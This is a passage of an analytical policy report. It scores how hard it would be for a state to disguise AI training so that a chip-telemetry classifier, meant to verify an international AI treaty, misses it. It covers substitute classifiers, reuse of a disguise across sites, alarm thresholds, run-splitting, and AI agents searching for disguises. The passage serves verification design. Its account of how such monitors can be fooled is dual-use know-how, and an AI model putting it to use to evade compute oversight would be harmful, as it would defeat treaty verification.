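| Change in the evaluators' judgement | Classifier secret | Classifier known to the host |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25: High | 14: Enhanced-Basic |
| Experts in two fields | 27: High | 16: Enhanced-Basic |
| Two weeks of work instead of a month | 23: Moderate | 12: Basic |
| The adapted software counts as standard | 21: Moderate | 10: Basic |
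| Two weeks of work and standard software | 19: Enhanced-Basic | 8: none |

The higher score also assumes that the host has no easier route, such as looking for a disguise without seeing the classifier. If an expert with the same tools found one that way in four months, the attack would score 13 + 6 + 4 = 23, and the classifier would lose the top grade. This is a realistic worry, because three of the five kinds of disguise that the telemetry classifier caught less than 90% of the time came from rounds before the testers had white-box access.

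The host could also build a substitute. Nvidia chips give their owners the same readings that the monitor uses, and Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and the source code of their workloads. An engineer could fit a similar classifier and practice the attack on it. The substitute would be equivalent to a "sibling product" under ENISA's smartcard rules. If evaluators scored it as restricted knowledge (3 points) and left the other factors unchanged, the total would be 17, and the monitor's classifier would resist attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic potential.

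Whether a disguise that fools the substitute also fools the real classifier must be tested by experiment. In the telemetry study, the refitted classifier still missed many recordings from white-box disguises it had not learned, which suggests that some disguises would fool both.

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except a key, which the user can replace. A classifier has no such key. The treaty body could refit it regularly and keep each new version secret, but it would have to show that disguises that worked on earlier versions fail against the new one. Until someone has shown this, the score that assumes the attacker knows the classifier is the safer basis for a certificate.

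### Reusing one disguise at many sites

The smartcard, security-box and MILS tables all have separate scores for identification and exploitation. This is useful for rating an attack by a state with many data centres, because the state pays to develop the attack software once, and technicians can then install it wherever the same classifier and chips are in use.

On the smartcard table, the hypothetical disguise scores 11 points for identification if the host knows the classifier (3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment). If the classifier is secret, critical knowledge adds 6 points, for 17 in all. A proficient technician with the script and standard tools could install the disguise at another site within a day, which adds 7 points (3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment). The total is 18 (Basic) with the classifier known and 24 (Enhanced-Basic) with it secret, so the secret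 classifier is rated two grades lower than under the CEM.

PSA Certified shows the effect of reuse with two attacks on a chip's start-up check. In both, an expert disturbs the power supply or the clock until the chip skips the check, which scores 11 points for identification. If the attack reveals a secret that all the devices share, a layman can load false software onto any of them within an hour, so exploitation adds 2 points, for a total of 13. If the attacker has to disturb each device separately, exploitation adds 9 points, for a total of 20.

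A treaty body could aim for something like the second case by installing a different classifier at each site. An expert might then need up to a week to adapt the disguise to each one. Information from the identification phase does not normally earn points again, but Bergé and colleagues make an exception for design details specific to each product. A separate secret classifier at each site would fall under this exception.

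| Arrangement | Classifiers secret | Classifiers known to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier everywhere | 17 + 7 = 24: Enhanced-Basic | 11 + 7 = 18: Basic |
| Different classifier at each site | 17 + 17 = 34: High | 11 + 12 = 23: Enhanced-Basic |

Using different classifiers helps only if a disguise that fools one usually fails against the others. Classifiers trained on the same recordings may share weaknesses, so the laboratory would have to test for this before awarding the extra points. Each version would also need its own measurements of misses and false alarms. A certificate should in any case print the two subtotals, since 17 + 7 and 7 + 17 give the same total but represent very different risks.

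A disguise may also combine several techniques, such as slowing the training and smoothing the power draw. The security-box rules forbid evaluators from rating each step of an attack separately and adding up the results. Bergé and colleagues suggest adding the scores and then removing whatever the steps share, such as an expert who works on all of them. PSA Certified notes that the correct total is always lower than the plain sum.

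### What the points leave out

Even a carefully agreed score measures only how hard a disguise is to produce. Inspectors also need to know how often disguises within the claimed level escape detection. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 kinds of disguise, with 60 independent training runs for each, and the classifier misses 3 runs of the worst kind. The measured miss rate for that kind is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence about all 20 kinds together, the limit rises to about 18%, so a certificate that gave only the 5% would make the classifier look more reliable than the tests had shown.

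The length of time being judged also matters. The telemetry classifier labels 30-second stretches, and it detected the hardest kind of disguise 42.6% of the time. A chip that trained all day with this disguise would raise about 1,230 alarms in 2,880 stretches if the misses fell at random. A chip doing only permitted work would raise about 88. Inspectors could easily tell the two apart by counting alarms over a day. But the 42.6% is an average of three variants, and an operator would choose the one that best avoided detection.

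The operator could also train for only part of the day. If inspectors ignored any chip with fewer than twice the normal number of alarms, he could run disguised training for almost two hours a day on every chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would equal about 7,700 chips training full time, before allowing for any slowdown. A certificate therefore has to state how much training an operator could hide below the alarm threshold, which a miss rate for single stretches does not measure.

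The laboratory has to measure false alarms and misses at the same threshold. The certificate should also give the throughput penalty, at equal model quality, of any disguise that evaded the classifier. Inspectors might tolerate a disguise that cuts training speed by 60% but not one that cuts it by 5%.

All of these figures depend on the sensors. Monfared and colleagues state that on current chips, a host that controls the computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. They distinguish four situations, in which inspectors trust neither the computer nor the chip; only a protected area in the computer; a secure channel between the two that the chip's vendor supports; or the computer but not the chip. None of these quite matches a telemetry classifier in a host state's data centre, where inspectors would need to trust the chip's readings inside a computer that they do not trust. The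 secure channel comes closest, but Monfared and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee an accurate account of how the chip's resources are used. The certificate must therefore name the parts that inspectors trust and explain how inspectors check them.

Finally, a rating becomes outdated with time. The security-box rules, like those for smartcards, stop counting the effort of inventing an attack once the certification body considers the attack established. This rule would remove 10 CEM points from the hypothetical disguise, lowering its score from 25 to 15 if the classifier is secret and from 14 to 4 if it is known. At 4 points, the classifier would get no grade. A single published paper could cause this drop, so a certificate should expire after certain events as well as on a set date.

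### A specimen certificate

The middle column below is an example for an imaginary classifier. The right-hand column shows how much of it could be filled in from Rahman and Tajdari's study.

| Entry | Specimen | Published telemetry study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 1 of the classifier resists Enhanced-Basic attackers who have a copy of it, on the chip model and software listed | No rating; nine Nvidia chip models |
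| Worst miss rate within the claim | 3 of 60 runs (5%); true rate below 18% for each of the 20 kinds of disguise tried, at 95% joint confidence | 57.4%, the average for three variants of one white-box disguise, with no effort score |
| Known exception | One disguise at 14 points (CEM scale), which escaped in 41 of 60 runs | White-box disguises that escaped up to 94% of the time before refitting |
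| Hidden compute covered | Any training that uses at least 64 chips for at least 24 hours; no claim for smaller or shorter runs | Tests on 1 to 8 chips |
| False alarms | 2 in 1,000 days of permitted work by a 64-chip group; true rate below 6.3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence | 3.1% of permitted work |
| Throughput penalty | The exception loses 60% of training speed at equal model quality | No measurement |
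| Sensor assumptions | The chip signs its readings, the operator cannot alter them, and the hardware checks the monitoring software at start-up; inspectors test all three every month | The same three guarantees, without a test of them |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the chips or their software change, or if anyone demonstrates a new disguise at 13 points or fewer | None |

The specimen assumes that the host has the classifier, so a leak would not invalidate its claim. The claim covers disguises rated up to 13 points, which Basic and Enhanced-Basic attackers could carry out. The profile would have to set in advance the miss rate that counts as a successful attack. If it limited the upper bound to 20%, the worst result, with a bound of 18%, would pass. The same classifier would fail a 15% limit, but it might pass after a longer test, since 6 misses in 120 runs would lower the bound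 to about 13%.

A site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,560 groups of 64. Inspectors would get about three false alarms a day at the measured false-alarm rate, and about ten at its upper bound. They would need a quick second check, such as asking the operator to repeat a job while they watch.

Evidence of this quality would take a lot of computing. The 1,200 disguised runs would each occupy 64 chips for a day, or 76,800 chip-days. Measuring false alarms on permitted work would take another 64,000 chip-days. Together, they would keep 1,000 chips busy for about 141 days, whereas the telemetry study used less than five chip-days in total. A laboratory could avoid most of this computing by testing smaller groups of chips, but it would then have to show that misses are no more common on larger groups.

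The treaty body would probably not leave the known exception in place. The developer could refit the classifier on recordings of that disguise before certification, which would remove the 41 misses from the certificate. But the refitted classifier would be a new product with untested weaknesses, so the laboratory would have to search again. The profile would therefore need to specify how much searching the laboratory must do without finding a weakness before it can stop.

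## Whether the scale can describe a state as the attacker

The specimen certificate claims resistance only up to Enhanced-Basic, while the likely cheater is a government with its own engineers, data centres and intelligence services. A higher grade might not help much, because the CEM's table stops adding points for time after six months, for skill once an attack needs experts in different fields, and for tools once it needs several specially made ones. Governments can go far beyond these limits.

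### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examined how AI companies could protect their trained models from theft. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five classes of attack by the people, time and money involved. The classes describe operations rather than groups, since a capable group may also run cheap, untargeted attacks. A later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same classes.

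| Class | Example | People | Time | Budget up to | CEM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | amateur | 1 | several days | 1,000 dollars | 4 |
| OC2 | professional hacker | 1 | several weeks | 10,000 dollars | 7–14 |
| OC3 | criminal syndicate | 10 | several months | 1 million dollars | 20–32 |
| OC4 | ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 | a year | 10 million dollars | 36 |
| OC5 | top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | years | 1 billion dollars | 36 |

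The last column gives a rough estimate of the highest-scoring disguise each class could produce. It includes points for time, expertise and equipment but none for knowledge or access, because the host owns the chips and may have the classifier. OC3, for example, scores 10 to 17 points for three to six months, 6 to 8 for experts in one or more fields, and 4 to 7 for specialised or bespoke tools. Both state classes reach 36, the maximum for these factors, although OC5 has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the other.

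A classifier earns the top grade, High, if the easiest disguise that defeats it scores at least 25. A disguise that took ten security specialists five months with specialised tools, or about four person-years of work, would score exactly 25 (15 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment). One that took 1,000 people three years would earn the classifier the same grade. Budgets in RAND's table rise a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, and roughly the last thousandfold of that increase falls within High.

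An AVA_VAN.5 certificate also permits known weaknesses that only an attacker beyond High could exploit. According to RAND's definition of OC4, the most capable states can run more than 100 operations at that level a year. A classifier could therefore hold the highest grade even if the laboratory that evaluated it knew of a disguise that a leading state could produce routinely.

Smaller states could afford this too. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 400 to 800 million dollars on cyber operations, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 limit. The United States Department of Defense allocated at least 3.7 billion dollars to cyber operations in 2020, enough for three operations at the OC5 limit.

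The two scales also measure different things. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the factors in RAND's classes as headcount, domain knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. The CEM gives no points for headcount and counts money only through the price of tools. The same paper describes a seven-level scale of attackers' sophistication, with "innovator" and "strategic" as the top two levels, above "expert". The CEM has no equivalent of those two levels, whereas RAND's OC5 team has expertise years ahead of anything public. Evaluators who rely on published research and their own experience are unlikely to find what such a team would.

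RAND's classes do not fit a treaty perfectly either. They cover attempts to steal something from an organisation, mostly by outsiders, although OC3 also includes the organisation's own staff. RAND warns that organisations are much harder to protect from the intelligence services of the country they are in, and a host state would always have this advantage. The experts also agreed less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about the weaker classes, and many said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Scores for OC4 and OC5 attackers, who matter most to a treaty, would therefore be the least reliable.

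A state would also be well placed to steal the classifier, which would remove the points for knowledge of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protecting technical secrets from OC4 and OC5 attackers might require, including isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A treaty body would have trouble meeting these conditions if it employed staff from rival governments, since the governments would first have to agree on who would vet each employee.

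### Adversary models in AI governance

Researchers on AI hardware governance tend to classify attackers by kind rather than budget. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, distinguishes commercial firms avoiding licence costs or reporting, well-resourced groups in permissive countries, and nation states with laboratories for taking chips apart. It lists restructuring a workload to evade a classifier as a realistic attack for the commercial firms, the weakest tier, so a state could presumably do it too.

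Ansari argues that chip security need not be perfect against states. Even a very capable state could not economically open and rewire thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors may find traces of the attempts, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on evidence of tampering. Neither argument applies to a disguise, which is software that an operator can copy to every chip at almost no cost and that leaves no physical trace. Ansari considers a hidden backdoor in chip design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, since it would affect a whole production run. Such a backdoor could also falsify a chip's telemetry, and the host would then not need a disguise.

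A second taxonomy, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), examines twenty ways to govern the use of trained models. It combines three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, end user, and someone who modifies the model. Fifteen of the twenty are backed by commercial technology already in production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Another rater independently assessed the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The conclusion about states appears to rest on Ansari's own judgement.

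The attacker's role also matters for workload classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips from an operator who runs them. The customer controls only their own programs, while the operator controls all the software on the machine and can change the schedule of work. A government might be an operator at home and, through a company, a customer in another country's data centre. It would have the same budget in both roles but different opportunities. Ansari describes a readiness rating as "a claim about a mechanism against a named adversary surface", and a classifier's certificate should likewise state the attacker's role alongside the grade.

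The treaty proposals assume the strongest kind of attacker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart ask readers to imagine an OC5 state with physical access to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* requires methods that work against states determined to conceal violations, and concludes that states will probably be able to circumvent the methods that rely on chips or attached devices until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The CEM's scale does not distinguish easier disguises from harder ones for attackers this strong.

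### Whether cheating is affordable

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari argue that if the telemetry is trustworthy, a cheater can only dilute training with other work or leave chips idle, and that the economics are "unviable at frontier scale". They do not appear to calculate the cost, but one can estimate the slowdown for the disguise in which they mixed training with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference. Training on a batch of data takes about three times as much computing as inference on it. If the batches are the same size, running *N* batches of inference for each batch of training makes training take (3 + *N*)/3 times as long. The four mixtures would therefore take about 1.7, 2.7, 4.3 and 7.7 times as long as ordinary training. The loss is smaller if the host has a use for the inference, such as serving customers.

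Scher and Thiergart take a different view of such costs, warning against inferring what states can do from the choices companies make to save money. They assume a cheater that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on evading verification. They therefore want verification to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, though they think weaker measures could help in combination. Their report predates the telemetry study, so it is not a reply to it, although Scher and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

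The two views lead to very different conclusions about a hypothetical run that needs 10,000 chips for 90 days at 2 dollars per chip-hour.

| Slowdown | Duration on the same chips | Computing cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 days | 43 million dollars | none |
| 2 times | 180 days | 86 million dollars | 43 million dollars |
| 4 times | 360 days | 173 million dollars | 130 million dollars |
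| 100 times | about 25 years | 4.3 billion dollars | 4.3 billion dollars |

A company whose rivals train without a disguise might well refuse to pay four times as much. For a state, the extra 130 million dollars is 13% of an OC5 budget. Rahman and Tajdari's argument is stronger for larger runs, because disguising a run ten times larger would cost an extra 1.3 billion dollars, more than the whole OC5 budget. Even that sum is within the range that Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

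The delay may also matter less to a state than to a company. If the other parties keep to the agreement, the cheater is competing with states that have stopped training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued and the host could use the new methods, a slowdown by a factor of *s* would have about the same effect on the computing required as losing this much progress:

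delay ≈ 8 months × log₂(*s*)

Doubling the training time would set the state's progress back eight months, and quadrupling it would set it back sixteen. A hundredfold slowdown would set it back about four and a half years. A government that expected a lasting advantage might accept the shorter delays.

The verdict on a classifier would depend on which view the parties adopt, even if everyone agreed on the points. If the parties accepted Rahman and Tajdari's argument, they could set a maximum slowdown, perhaps twofold, and treat any disguise above it as "not practical", as ENISA does with smartcard attacks that take too long. A classifier could then earn the top grade even if it were fooled by a disguise that quadrupled the training time. Under Scher and Thiergart's standard, the limit would be a hundredfold slowdown, and every disguise with a measured penalty so far would count against the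 classifier, since none raised the computing needed as much as fourfold. Their standard seems better suited to a state for medium-sized runs like the one in the table. Neither side has evidence of how much slowdown governments would accept, so the parties would have to negotiate the limit.

### Grades above High

One fix would be to add grades above High, defined by the attacker's labour and money instead of points. RAND's classes could serve as a guide for setting the boundaries.

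| Possible grade | Easiest known disguise needs more than | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|
| High-3 | 5 person-years or 1 million dollars | OC3 |
| High-4 | 100 person-years or 10 million dollars | OC4 |
| High-5 | 3,000 person-years or 1 billion dollars | OC5 |

The person-year limits are RAND's headcounts multiplied by six months for OC3, one year for OC4 and three years for OC5. A disguise that exceeds either limit is beyond the corresponding class. On this scale, the disguise that took ten specialists five months would no longer earn the classifier the same grade as the one that took 1,000 people three years. The specialists' disguise needs only about four person-years, so if it also costs less than a million dollars, the classifier would not even reach High-3.

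Evaluators would find the higher grades hard to justify. A laboratory team of five searching for three months would spend a little over one person-year, about an eightieth of the effort in an OC4 operation. If the team found no disguise, the parties would learn little about what 100 people could find in a year. To extrapolate, as ENISA allows for chip cards, evaluators would need to know how the effort grows, and nobody has yet shown this for disguised workloads.

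Finding a weakness may also take much less effort than a classifier's grade implies. Roche needed only modest equipment to find the flaw in the YubiKey's chip that about 80 evaluations had missed. A team could similarly defeat a High-4 classifier with one good idea rather than 100 person-years of work.

### A minimum cost of cheating

Another repair would replace the attacker's grade with an estimate of the least a state would have to spend on a hidden training run. For a particular disguise, the cost per run is roughly:

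cost of cheating = *D*/*k* + (*s* − 1) × *C*

*D* is the cost of developing the disguise, *k* the number of runs that use it, *s* the slowdown, and *C* the computing cost of an undisguised run. If a team spends a million dollars on a disguise that doubles the time for one 43-million-dollar run, cheating costs about 44 million dollars, and development is only 2% of that. If a disguise with the same development cost slows the run by 5%, cheating costs about 3.2 million dollars, and development is nearly a third of that. Attack-potential points measure only the development effort, so both disguises get the same score.

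For a state, *D* may be lower than a laboratory's estimate. RAND notes that analysts often judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, such as 500,000 dollars for a way to run code through the Chrome browser. A state that already has the staff, tools and techniques pays far less for each additional attack. A host whose engineers already write software for its own AI chips would pay only for the extra work on the disguise. The certificate should state whether its figure assumes such a host.

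The state could also bypass the classifier by using chips it never declared, forging the telemetry, or splitting a run into parts below the treaty limit. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari cites a model in which someone could present the training of the language model BLOOM as 58 separate runs. A classifier might correctly label every part as training without revealing that together they broke the limit.

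The state would choose the cheapest way to cheat, so the cost of that route would be the overall minimum. If running the job on undeclared chips cost an extra 60 million dollars, improving the classifier until a disguise cost 400 million would not raise that minimum above 60 million. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that costs add up when several monitors watch the same run, because a cheater would have to fool the monitors of the chip, the cluster and the building at once. The total would be less than the sum of the separate costs if one technique fooled several monitors.

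A minimum cost of this kind would still be only an upper bound, because someone might find a cheaper route. The certificate could state the cost of the cheapest demonstrated route and, separately, how hard the laboratories looked for a cheaper one. Each party could compare that cost with what it thought cheating was worth to its rivals, and the parties would not have to agree on which class of attacker each rival belonged to. The comparison would remain uncertain, because wages differ between countries and a government may not value chips it already owns at the market price. Scher and Thiergart also expect the benefits of a violation to look very large to some states.

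### When AI agents supply the skill

Both the points table and the grades in person-years are based on the assumption that skilled work is scarce. AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, weaken this assumption. In *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, Ansari explains that a model with modest ability on its own can become a powerful agent when software gives it tools, a lasting memory and outside resources. How much time agents save on disguising workloads is unknown, partly because the published experiments do not appear to record the hours people spent.

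The effect on a rating could still be large. In the earlier hypothetical example, an expert spent a month on a disguise for a classifier the host already had, and the attack scored 14 points. If a proficient engineer directing agents could finish the same work in a week, the score would be 8 (1 + 3 + 4), and the classifier would earn no grade. If one proficient engineer and the agents could complete the ten specialists' five-month project in a month, its score would fall from 25 to 11 (4 + 3 + 4). The classifier's grade would drop from High to Basic, although neither the classifier nor the disguise had changed.

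Evaluators would also have to decide how to score the agent. Under the CEM, a publicly available agent would be standard equipment and add no points, so only the skill of the person directing it would count. An agent that only a few organisations have could count as specialised or bespoke, which would add 4 to 7 points. A state with its own AI developers might have better agents than the evaluation laboratory, so a laboratory that tested with public agents could overestimate the effort the state needed.

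A treaty that restricted training but allowed inference would not limit this kind of labour. Agents run on inference, so the host could use thousands of copies on monitored chips to look for disguises, and the classifier would correctly label their work as permitted. Running many copies at once would also shorten the elapsed time, the factor the CEM gives the most points. A limit of 100 person-years would then mean little unless the parties agreed on how many hours of agent work equalled one person-year.

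Some costs would remain. Whoever develops a disguise has to run it on real chips to check that the model still learns, and agents' reasoning can't replace those tests. Small experiments would cost little, but rehearsing a run on thousands of chips would cost much more. Even if agents reduced *D* to almost nothing, the hidden run that doubled its computing time would still cost an extra 43 million dollars. A rating based on minimum cost would therefore change less than one based on points or person-years, provided that the disguise slowed the run substantially. If agents found a disguise that caused hardly any slowdown, the minimum cost would collapse too.

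Laboratories could use agents in their own search and test far more disguises for the same money. They would have to repeat the search when better agents appeared, even if the classifier and the chips had not changed. They would also have to control what the agents could read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted information to unauthorized staff. An agent with access to the classifier's thresholds and training data could expose them to the host's engineers in the same way.
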